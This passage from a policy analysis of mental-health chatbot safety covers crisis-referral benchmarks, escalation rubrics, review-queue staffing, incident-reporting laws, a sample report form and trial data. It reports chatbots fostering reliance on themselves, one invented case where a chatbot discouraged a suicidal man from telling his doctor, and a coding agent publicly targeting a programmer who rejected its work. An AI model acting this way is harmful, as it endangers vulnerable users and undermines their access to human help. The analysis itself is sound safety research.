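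The invented companion chatbot's tick box would not exempt it from Adam's Law. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. The draft regulations reject self-declared ages, and they will probably set the standard for users who arrive through a web browser.

### Why referrals fail

In October 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported in TIME that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. That description matches *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test published the same month by researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians also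 revised each conversation's checklist of what a good reply would include. Three language models then judged the final replies of 25 chatbot models against the checklists.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted for directing the user to help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of those conversations still offered some route to a human, but in 18% of them the final reply offered none, and in 5.5% no reply did. These are about 6% and 2% of all fully recognised crises.

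The larger weakness was in de-escalation, where the median model met only 46% of the criteria, compared with 94.5% for avoiding harmful content. The best model met 74.6% of the de-escalation criteria, so much of the shortfall is avoidable. An operator that tested only whether its chatbot refused dangerous requests would miss this problem. The scores are sensitive to reply length, however, so small differences between models mean little.

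Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how chatbots respond when a person turns down a referral. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused help each time the chatbot suggested it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations and almost always named a specific service. They differed in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first, with an average of 0.01. All five newer versions that the researchers could compare with a predecessor stopped recommending help sooner than the older version.

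Persistence alone is a poor measure of quality. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked about the user's safety after the change of subject. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help, but they seldom suggested contacting anyone else. When the user told Claude Opus 5 that they would rather keep talking to it, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. That may comfort someone for a short time, but it also encourages them to rely on a chatbot, which cannot help them in person.

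The chatbot asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of the replies in which it urged them to seek help. The reason matters because someone who dreads phone calls may be willing to send a text, and someone who fears the cost may not know that a crisis line is free. The fictional woman who said she would contact her sister might have accepted help writing the message, and the chatbot could have asked the next day whether she had sent it.

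The refusals came from a script, and real users may soften or explain themselves. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions and safety systems that companies add to their apps. But refusal itself is realistic. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that when people searching online about suicide see a crisis line, only a minority call it, and that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

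Sophie Rottenberg, the woman in NPR's account who confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist, had exchanges with it that run to nearly 1,800 pages before her death. ChatGPT recommended 988, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. We can't tell from the record whether it did, since Rottenberg might have told nobody in any case. But she already had a therapist who could have acted, and ChatGPT had no channel to reach them. Grow Therapy's design would have provided one, and a trusted contact might have, if she had chosen to name someone.

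### Too little escalation, and too much

An operator that measures only how often its system refers people to help will push the system towards referring everyone. Areias and colleagues avoid this with a rubric that also counts excessive responses as errors. The rubric has four categories, shown here with invented examples.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | A clear response in proportion to the danger | The chatbot asks a user with suicidal thoughts about a plan, gives a crisis line and returns to the subject later |
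| Under-escalation | A response that is incomplete or too weak | The chatbot gives a crisis line to a user with a plan for that night but asks nothing |
| Over-escalation | A response stronger than the message warrants | The chatbot pauses the conversation when a student writes that an exam will kill her |
| No escalation | The chatbot ignores or dismisses the danger | The chatbot continues a word game after a user says goodbye for good |

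The psychologists applied this rubric to conversations between simulated patients and two models, each with and without a safety system. In that system, a classifier flagged possible danger and a second model checked the flag. If the second model confirmed it, written clinical guidance shaped the reply. With the system, the estimated chance of proper escalation rose from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat. Over-escalation rose slightly for Qwen, from 6.5% to 8.1%, and showed no clear change for GPT-5-chat.

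The estimates have wide margins of error, and most of the researchers work for Sword Health, which built the system. The estimates also concern what the chatbot wrote, so they don't show whether a real person would have reached help. Even so, the result suggests that an operator can correct weak responses without sending many more people to crisis services unnecessarily.

Operators can use the same four categories to grade how reviewers and clinicians handle cases. A reviewer who closes a case after the user describes a plan has under-escalated, and a clinician who calls the police about a song lyric has over-escalated. An operator that samples closed cases every month and publishes the share in each category would give outsiders figures to check.

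### What the review queue costs

Scult and colleagues reject proposals that a clinician approve everything a mental health chatbot writes, because people are poor at watching for rare errors and even motivated observers struggle to stay attentive for more than half an hour. Such review would also be unworkable for a large service. At five minutes each, the companion chatbot's 10 million weekly conversations would take about 833,000 hours to read, which would require nearly 28,000 reviewers reading for 30 hours a week.

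Reading only the flagged cases is feasible. With the classifier that has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the operator receives about 22,700 flags a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes roughly 1,900 hours.

| Arrangement | Cases staff read | Staff hours a week | Reviewers needed | People at risk whose cases nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read every flag | 22,670 | 1,889 | 63 | 300 |
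| A second automated check filters the flags first | 6,559 | 547 | 18 | 435 |
| Staff read every flag and talk for 30 minutes to each person correctly flagged | 22,670 | 3,239 | 108 | 300 |

The second row assumes that the extra check removes 80% of the false alarms and 5% of the correct flags. The check cuts the staff by more than two-thirds, but 135 more people in danger each week never reach a reviewer. The third row approximates a human takeover like the one in China's draft rules.

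If a reviewer costs $40 per paid hour and spends ten hours of a 40-hour week on breaks, training and notes, reading every flag would cost about $5.2 million a year, or $2.60 per weekly user. A company might consider that expensive for a free product, but could afford it for one with a monthly subscription.

Staffing based on the weekly total can leave too few reviewers at busy hours. If flags arrived evenly, about 135 would arrive each hour, and 12 reviewers on duty at any moment could keep up, because each can read 12 an hour. If the rate doubled to 270 an hour late in the evening, the same 12 reviewers would fall behind by 126 cases an hour. After three hours, 378 people would be waiting, and the last of them would wait more than two and a half hours. To meet a one-hour limit, the operator has to staff for the busy hours and put the most urgent cases first. It should also publish the longest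 waits, since the average could look good even if hundreds of people waited longer than the limit.

Reviewers need to be accurate as well as fast. About seven in eight cases would be false alarms, and a reviewer who has just dismissed several may be too quick to dismiss a real one. If reviewers wrongly closed 5% of the correctly flagged cases, they would miss another 135 people a week. The operator could measure how often this happens by mixing old cases with known answers into the queue. It should also limit how long anyone reads without a break, both for accuracy and because the work is distressing.

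### The case against pauses and forced disclosure

If a chatbot goes silent after a person describes a suicidal plan, the person may feel rejected. Areias and colleagues warn that unnecessary escalation can disrupt support, damage trust and drive people away. The person can also open another chatbot within seconds, perhaps one with no safeguards. Scult and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say that their clients generally recognise the value of a supervised tool. Those clients have a therapist, so the same may not be true of companion chatbot users, who may have nobody to support them.

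AB 1988 justifies the pause with a finding that interrupting rumination can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity. It attributes this to crisis counselling research but names no study. The claim is plausible when a counsellor guides the pause, but much less convincing when software stops answering someone who is alone at night.

Some conversations are part of the danger. If a chatbot has begun to encourage a suicidal user, continuing the conversation does not support them. An operator can stop the open-ended replies without leaving the person in silence. During a conversation pause, the companion chatbot could switch to a short script that clinicians have written and tested. The chatbot would ask whether the person is safe, keep the crisis line on screen and say when a human will join. This seems better than either version of AB 1988, provided the human arrives when promised.

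Compulsory alerts give people a stronger reason to hide their thoughts than scanning alone does. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that people feel they are a burden to others, and like chatbots because they are always available and don't judge. If users learn that certain words trigger a call to their mother, some will avoid those words.

This is a strong argument against alerting anyone an adult has not chosen. It is weaker against alerting a contact the user named while well, especially if the reviewer first tells the user about the alert and offers them the chance to make the call themselves. Children are different because their parents are responsible for their safety and a child may not be able to judge the danger. But the parent may be the source of the danger. Adam's Law allows for this by exempting notices that could cause serious harm,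 though an operator can apply the exemption only if it knows about the risk. The reviewer should therefore check the conversation for signs of abuse before alerting a parent, even if that takes a few extra minutes.

Sending the police carries the greatest risk. Officers called to a mental health crisis have sometimes injured or killed the person they came to help, and a visit can end in a forced hospital admission. False alarms expose more people to these risks. Even if reviewers caught 95% of the companion chatbot's false alarms, referring the rest to the police would send officers to about 1,000 people a week who had shown no explicit sign of suicidal planning or intent.

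Emergency services may still be the only people who can reach someone in time after a suicide attempt. The operator should call them only when a clinician or senior reviewer believes that life is in immediate danger. It should ask for an ambulance or, where one exists, a mobile mental health team, and tell the dispatcher what it knows about weapons. The user's consent matters less when the threat is to someone else, because the potential victim has not agreed to the risk. If a person is harmed during a visit that the operator requested, staff should record and grade the harm like any other adverse event.

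## Reporting to regulators and the public

Once staff have done what they can for a person, the operator has to decide whom else to tell. Suppose a 41-year-old man talks to the invented companion chatbot for seven months and then dies by suicide. Eight days later, his sister emails the operator messages in which the chatbot discouraged him from telling his doctor about his suicidal thoughts. Under the main AI and chatbot laws of the European Union, California and New York, the operator would not have to report his death to any authority, although the developer of the underlying model might.

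Each row of the table assumes that the man lived where the law applies.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Does his death require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | 10 days for a death, from December 2027 at the earliest | No, because companionship is not a high-risk use |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | 10 days for a death | Yes, if the developer suspects that its model contributed |
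| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model, to a state office | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No |
| US device rules (part 803) | Manufacturer, to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | Only if the product is a medical device |
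| California's SB 243 | Operator, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Once a year, from July 2027 | No, though any crisis referral he received would count |
| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Operator, to a parent | As soon as practicable, from July 2027 | No, because he was an adult |
| New York's S9051B | Nobody | None | No |

### The European Union

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of several listed harms. The current list, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes death and serious harm to health. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that a causal link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days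 after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days. The first report can be incomplete.

These duties have not started yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments published in July 2026 moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

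The companion chatbot would probably remain outside Article 73 even then. The stand-alone category covers fields such as employment, education and migration, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and companionship is not among them. A voice version that inferred emotions from users' speech might qualify as high-risk emotion recognition, but this chatbot works only in text. If it were sold as a medical device, Article 73 would require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and deaths would fall under the EU's device rules.

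Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable models) have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This duty began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act requires reports only "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from the general-purpose AI code of practice, which is voluntary and which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance.

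act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists those deadlines. Developers have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved in a death is enough. Developers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and they keep the records for at least five years.

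So the developer would have to report the man's death if it had reason to suspect its model, but his sister wrote to the operator, not the developer. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the code requires signatories to monitor the news, research and incident databases, and to give other companies, users and third parties a way to report incidents. The companion chatbot's operator could use that channel, but the code doesn't require it to. Developers could close this gap by writing a reporting duty into their licences.

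The code also does not clearly cover psychological harm. The appendix on artificialintelligenceact.eu specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists public mental health only among the examples that developers should consider when looking for further risks. A developer that had never assessed this risk might not recognise a suicide as something to report.

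### Frontier AI laws and medical devices

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power) to report "critical safety incidents". Most of these involve either a catastrophe or a loss of control or security that has injured someone. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Even 51 suicides in 51 homes would not meet that threshold, because they would not be a single incident. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline but also targets catastrophic harm.

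US device reporting rules come much closer to covering the man's case. Under part 803, a manufacturer must report when it learns of information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death. Poor design and user error both count. The sister's email would probably be enough if the company sold its chatbot as a treatment for depression. But a product is a device only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the company makes no medical claims for its companion chatbot. Two companies could therefore run the same model, receive the same email and have different duties because they advertise it differently. This gives a company a reason to avoid calling its product a treatment, even when it knows many users are ill.

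### California's and New York's chatbot laws

Under SB 243, operators of companion chatbots must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report starting in July 2027. *Business and Professions Code section 22603* requires the report to include the number of crisis referrals issued in the previous calendar year and a description of the operator's protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. The report may contain only these items, so an operator that wanted to disclose the number of deaths it knew about would have to do so elsewhere.

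Adam's Law requires much more, but only of operators that allow children to use their chatbots. According to the text on GovBuddy, from July 2027 these operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. The invented operator changes its model, instructions or memory about once a month, so it might need up to 12 assessments a year. It must document these assessments but does not have to send them to the state.

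Independent audits begin by 1 January 2029 and repeat every two years, with an extra audit before any substantial modification that increases the risk to children. The operator sends a summary to the state's Attorney General and posts a shorter one online. The Attorney General can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The companion chatbot would have to bring in $250 a year from each of its 2 million weekly users to reach that level, so it would probably avoid an audit for five years.

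The law's incident rules rely on complaints. Operators must give outsiders a way to report risks to children, and the Attorney General must open a complaint channel by 2028. If the man had been 16, the operator would have had to tell a parent and preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years, but only if it knew that the death was based on those conversations. It would not have had to tell the state. The enacted text omits two provisions from an earlier version of the bill analysed by the California Legislature, which would have required the Attorney General to publish annual findings from the audits and give qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data.

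New York's S9051B takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits 12 kinds of chatbot feature for minors, including flattery, encouragement of self-harm and claims to be human. The Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation and must maintain a website for complaints, but the law requires no risk assessment, audit or incident report.

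One of the 12 prohibitions could make detection harder. It bars chatbots from using information about a minor's health or wellbeing from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before. It has no exception for safety, so it might prohibit notes, such as OpenAI's safety summaries, that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Adam's Law, by contrast, exempts information necessary for a child's safety from its restrictions on memory.

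### What a referral count leaves out

Suppose the companion chatbot shows a crisis line once a week to everyone its classifier flags. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would issue about 1.18 million referrals a year. Raising the specificity to 99.9% without losing sensitivity would cut that to about 244,000. The same number of users in danger would receive a referral, so the drop would come from fewer false alarms.

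The number of referrals can also fall because the system has become worse. If sensitivity then dropped to 45%, the operator would report about 174,000 referrals. The system would look safer than before, but it would miss 1,650 people at risk every week instead of 300.

Even an accurate count of referrals would not show how many people contacted the crisis line, went to hospital or died. It would also include repeat referrals of the same person, and the law does not require the operator to state how many users it has. The count can show that an operator issues almost no referrals, which would be worth investigating. To learn anything about harm, an outsider would need at least the number of different people referred, the total number of users, and the deaths and hospital admissions known to the operator.

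### Products outside the definitions

California defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots, because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than what its maker designed it for. But a chatbot that retains nothing between conversations may fall outside the definition, even if people tell it they are suicidal. The law excludes customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

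Adam's Law goes further by excluding chatbots that employers provide only to their staff and those that colleges provide only for educational settings. The law might therefore not cover an employer's wellbeing chatbot, even though its users could be under great stress and afraid to tell a manager.

New York's definition is much broader and covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. A customer service bot is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, so a bank's chatbot that can discuss a customer's loneliness would not be exempt. The Business Council of New York State called the definition overly broad and warned that the bill would effectively ban minors from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

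A reporting law doesn't need as narrow a definition as a law that bans features. An operator whose chatbot is never used by anyone in crisis would have nothing to report, so the law would place little burden on that operator. Legislators could require incident reporting for every chatbot open to the public and reserve audits and design rules for products with more vulnerable users.

### A test of escalation criteria on ten incidents

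Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether written criteria would pick out the incidents that deserve attention. They drew on AI laws and on reporting rules from fields such as public health and finance to write their own eight criteria, which work as a sequence of questions:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
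3. Did the AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these requires immediate escalation.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale)?
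6. Does containing the harm require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The possible outcomes are "escalate", which calls for international coordination; "alert", which calls for information sharing or support; and "discard". The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, then varied the facts to see when the outcome would change.

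| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met the test for immediate escalation |
| Thousands of people used Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
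| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | A sign of wider risk, without severe harm |
| Police in India disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
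| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not in the causal chain |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written propaganda | Escalate | Linked campaigns across borders, with lasting damage |
| A pro-Russian network seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | The same |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents with an identifiable role for AI. They worked less well for psychological harm, because nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the person would have come to harm without the chatbot. The case escalated only because criterion 4 let the researchers combine many conversations.

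Even then, the result depended on judgment, because the written severity scale had no rule for combining categories. Neither the psychological harm nor the sexualised images reached level 4 in any single category, though both reached level 3 in several. A different team might have rated both cases level 3 and escalated neither.

A reporting rule limited to harm caused by AI would also leave out failures like the one alleged in the school shooting case. Discarding that case made sense under criterion 1, because the company was accused of failing to pass on a warning, not of causing the violence through its AI. But an operator that misses a credible threat should still record a system failure if its written standard required it to act.

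Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in current laws that lead to missed incidents. One is that most rules require a report only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only after it has led to harm, and the EU definition has only a partial exception, for fundamental rights. In public health, by contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any smallpox case at once. An AI developer may see a dangerous event inside its system but never learn what happened outside it. In the invented chatbot case, the man with bipolar disorder closed his account after the dangerous advice, so nobody knows whether he came to harm, and no law discussed here would require a report.

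Most rules also assess incidents individually. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but a reviewer who graded them separately might rate each one as only moderately harmful. EU financial firms already have to assess computer failures together when they share a root cause. An AI operator could do the same with replies that repeat the same dangerous advice.

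A threshold of "serious harm to a person's health" is impractical because developers cannot measure it in their data. SB 53's thresholds are measurable but so high that they exclude most harm to individuals. The EU's financial rules set several moderate thresholds, such as an incident that affects more than 10% of users or lasts more than 24 hours. Thresholds like these would suit a chatbot outage better than a suicide, because a single death can matter however few users are affected.

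The fourth pattern concerns standing conditions, which have no clear beginning or end. If a rule treats continuing psychological harm as an incident, the alarm never stops, and if it does not, nobody reports the harm. The paper proposes monitoring the harm's prevalence and escalating when it exceeds a set tolerance. To show the scale, the paper cites OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users, or about 500,000 people, and says it covers psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI counted suicidal planning or intent separately, at about twice that share, so the paper understates the problem.

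Better thresholds depend on agreed definitions of harm, and those definitions are useless without data. AI developers own most of the data but have the least incentive to report it, so Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting. They also propose adjusting severity for the user's vulnerability, since a reply that is harmless to most people can be dangerous to someone with psychosis.

Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often any law would fail. The researchers also tested their own criteria for international coordination, so "discard" does not mean that a national regulator should ignore the case. But the four patterns come from the wording of the laws as well as the test, and the man's death is an example of at least two of them. SB 53 would exclude it as too small, and no rule would require anyone to combine it with similar deaths at other companies.

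### A government system, and what public databases can add

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argued for a government-run reporting system in their 2025 report on frontier AI policy for California. They reasoned that no safety policy prevents every harm, so governments need to learn what happens after release. Developers would have to report adverse events, and users could report them voluntarily. The government would start with a narrow set of events and pass its findings to agencies that already had authority over the problem. If no agency did, legislators could use the reports to see where a new law was needed.

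This argument applies especially well to chatbots, because a central office could notice that similar deaths at different companies all involve the same version of a model. The proposal's main weakness is its focus on developers. In the invented case, the operator received the email, holds the conversations and wrote the instructions, so it should have to report too. SB 53 gave California a reporting channel, but only for catastrophic risks.

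Public databases already record some incidents. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports about the same event. It includes alleged harms, and the editors note how confident they are about the cause. Nine of the ten incidents in the stress test had entries there. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to collect cases from the news. Both are open to everyone, cover many companies and can preserve cases that an operator would prefer people to forget. An outsider could check whether an operator's own reports mention the cases listed in them.

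The databases cannot replace reports from operators. Their editors cannot see full conversations, model versions or the number of users, and cannot compel a company to answer questions. They rarely learn of near misses or of people who recover privately. The three US cases that Mengesha and colleagues found in the OECD's collection for 2025 therefore cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots contribute to self-harm.

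### A usable report form

The European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). It covers dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence and the provider's response. Later reports add a root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses. The form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, as act legal points out.

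The form below adds that field and several others that a chatbot operator would need. The entries describe the man's case as it stood one day after his sister's email.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Initial report, with an update due on 17 November 2026 |
| Sender and recipient | The operator's safety lead, to the model's developer |
| Key dates | First conversation 9 March, death 11 October, operator informed 19 October, report sent 20 October |
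| Person | Man aged 40 to 44, Ireland, who had mentioned depression |
| Event and source | Death by suicide, according to a relative, with no official record yet |
| Severity and seriousness | Grade 5, serious |
| Chatbot's conduct | Grade 3: on 2 and 6 October it discouraged him from telling his doctor about suicidal thoughts |
| Causality | Conditional until medical records arrive, provisionally "possible" because depression could also explain the death |
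| Expectedness | Unexpected, because the operator's list of foreseen harms does not include advice against seeing a doctor |
| Product version | Model version 4.1 and instruction set 37, both since 14 September, with memory switched on |
| Detection and response | Classifier version 12 flagged the conversation on 2 October, and a reviewer closed the case after 40 minutes |
| Exposure | 212 conversations in seven months, and 2 million weekly users on the same version |
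| Replay | Similar advice in 31 of 100 attempts, against 3 of 100 with the previous version |
| Related cases | The same advice in 46 other conversations since 14 September, with outcomes unknown |
| Action taken | Restricted replies about medical care on 20 October, after saving the original configuration |
| Missing information | Medical records, official cause of death, any use of other chatbots |

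Without the version field, the developer would know that the chatbot sometimes gave dangerous advice, but not that the advice became ten times as common after the September update. The model's name alone would be too vague, because versions of the same model can differ in training, tools and safeguards. The operator changed both the model and its own instructions on 14 September, so engineers would next need to replay the conversation with one change at a time to separate their effects.

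Saving the original configuration before the fix is just as important. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A chatbot operator can save a copy and send a short notice within minutes, and it should not leave dangerous advice online while it waits for a reply.

If the model counts as having systemic risk and its developer has signed the code, the developer should send its own first report to the AI Office by 30 October, without waiting for the medical records.

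### Liability, privacy and too many reports

Companies fear that a report will become evidence against them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. In the United States, a family's lawyers could ask a court for the report, so the operator's lawyers might advise staff to write as little as possible.

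International aviation rules offer a partial answer by requiring investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. A similar rule makes sense for the reviewer who closed the man's case after 40 minutes. Reviewers who expect punishment will hide their mistakes, and the operator will not learn that its guidance was unclear. The company needs less protection. A law could prevent courts from treating a timely report as an admission of fault, while still letting the man's family use the conversations as evidence and penalising companies that report late or not at all.

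Blanket confidentiality is harder to justify than limited confidentiality. EU authorities must protect trade secrets, and the AI Office must publish its enforcement decisions, but Article 73 doesn't require incident reports to be published. Adam's Law also keeps full audit reports secret. These rules may make companies more candid with regulators, but they prevent outsiders from knowing how many reports a regulator has received or whether it acted on them. Regulators could publish the number of reports for each product, the type of harm, the version involved and the action taken without revealing conversations or source code.

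A few details can identify someone even without a name, particularly after a death that the local press has covered. The form therefore gives an age range and a country, and describes the dangerous replies instead of including a transcript. EU data protection law generally does not cover people who have died, but it protects the sister and anyone else he discussed. If investigators need the conversations, they should read them under controlled access and tell the family where possible.

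Whether a regulator receives too many reports depends on what triggers one. If the companion chatbot's operator had to report every weekly flag, it would send about 1.18 million reports a year, most of them about people who were not in danger. If it instead had to report every suicide it knew of within 30 days of a user's last conversation, a regulator could read all the reports. At the background rate assumed earlier, there would be at most about 180 a year, and probably far fewer, because the operator would not learn of most deaths.

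The AI Act's trigger depends on whether the company suspects a causal link, so a company could avoid reporting a death by not investigating it. A trigger based on timing would avoid this problem, because the operator would report the death first and assess the cause afterwards. Most of the deaths would have happened without the chatbot, so the regulator should publish the totals alongside the number expected among similar people. Near misses are too numerous to report individually, but the operator could submit them monthly, grouped by cause. It should report a group immediately if the same dangerous reply is still reaching users.

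## Estimating how often harm occurs

Suppose the companion chatbot's operator records 40 serious adverse events in one week among 2 million users. Staff can't tell whether that number is alarming unless they know how many to expect, so a stopping rule needs an expected rate. The operator can estimate that rate from trials of similar chatbots, where researchers know who took part and for how long, or from its own product in use, which has enough users for rare events to appear.

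### What trials have recorded

The first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI took place at Dartmouth, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot, Therabot, or to a waiting list. The 106 people who received Therabot used it for about six hours each over four weeks, and their symptoms improved more than those of the waiting-list group. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice, 13 times.

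Later papers disagree about how many adverse events occurred in the Therabot trial. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, treat the 13 corrected replies as adverse events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports that the trial recorded none. The corrected replies are better classed as system failures, and the 15 interventions as possible adverse events that still need grading. An operator that took a rate from this trial without checking the definitions could base it on 0, 13, 15 or 28 events.

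*Safety and User Experience*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, compared two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, in late 2023. For two weeks, 81 adults used a version with generative AI and 79 used a version that followed fixed rules. The safety plan included guidelines for stopping the trial after a serious study-related safety event, but none occurred. The team also read all 2,207 generated replies and found no breach of its written rules, though one reply unfortunately told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

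A classifier flagged possible talk of harm at least once for 17 people in the generative group and 13 in the other. The product as a whole had no serious event in two weeks. But Woebot never passed a flagged message to the language model, so the trial did not test how generative AI would answer someone in danger.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a medical chatbot rather than a companion or therapist. Google's AMIE asked 100 patients about their symptoms before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched each conversation live, with instructions to stop it for any of four reasons:

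- immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else
- significant distress related to the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to end the session

No doctor stopped a conversation, but doctors made three remarks to patients: one to check for a possible emergency, one to explain when to seek emergency care, and one to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future.

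*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) was a larger study with no comparison group. It followed two groups of US adults, 624 and then 650, who used a wellness chatbot called Sona. In the second group, 172 people (26.5%) triggered at least one suicide risk alert within 30 days, usually through a questionnaire and sometimes through what they told the chatbot. These alerts show how many users might need help, but not how many Sona harmed, since 133 of the 650 had already reported suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm on the questionnaire at the start.

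Most trials have not counted harm systematically. Olisaeloka and colleagues found 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots published by July 2025. Only the Therabot and Woebot trials had a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none of the 21 studies defined what an adverse event was. A separate review, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, found no serious event that researchers attributed directly to a chatbot, but many of the studies it covered did not report on adverse events.

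### What a zero can rule out

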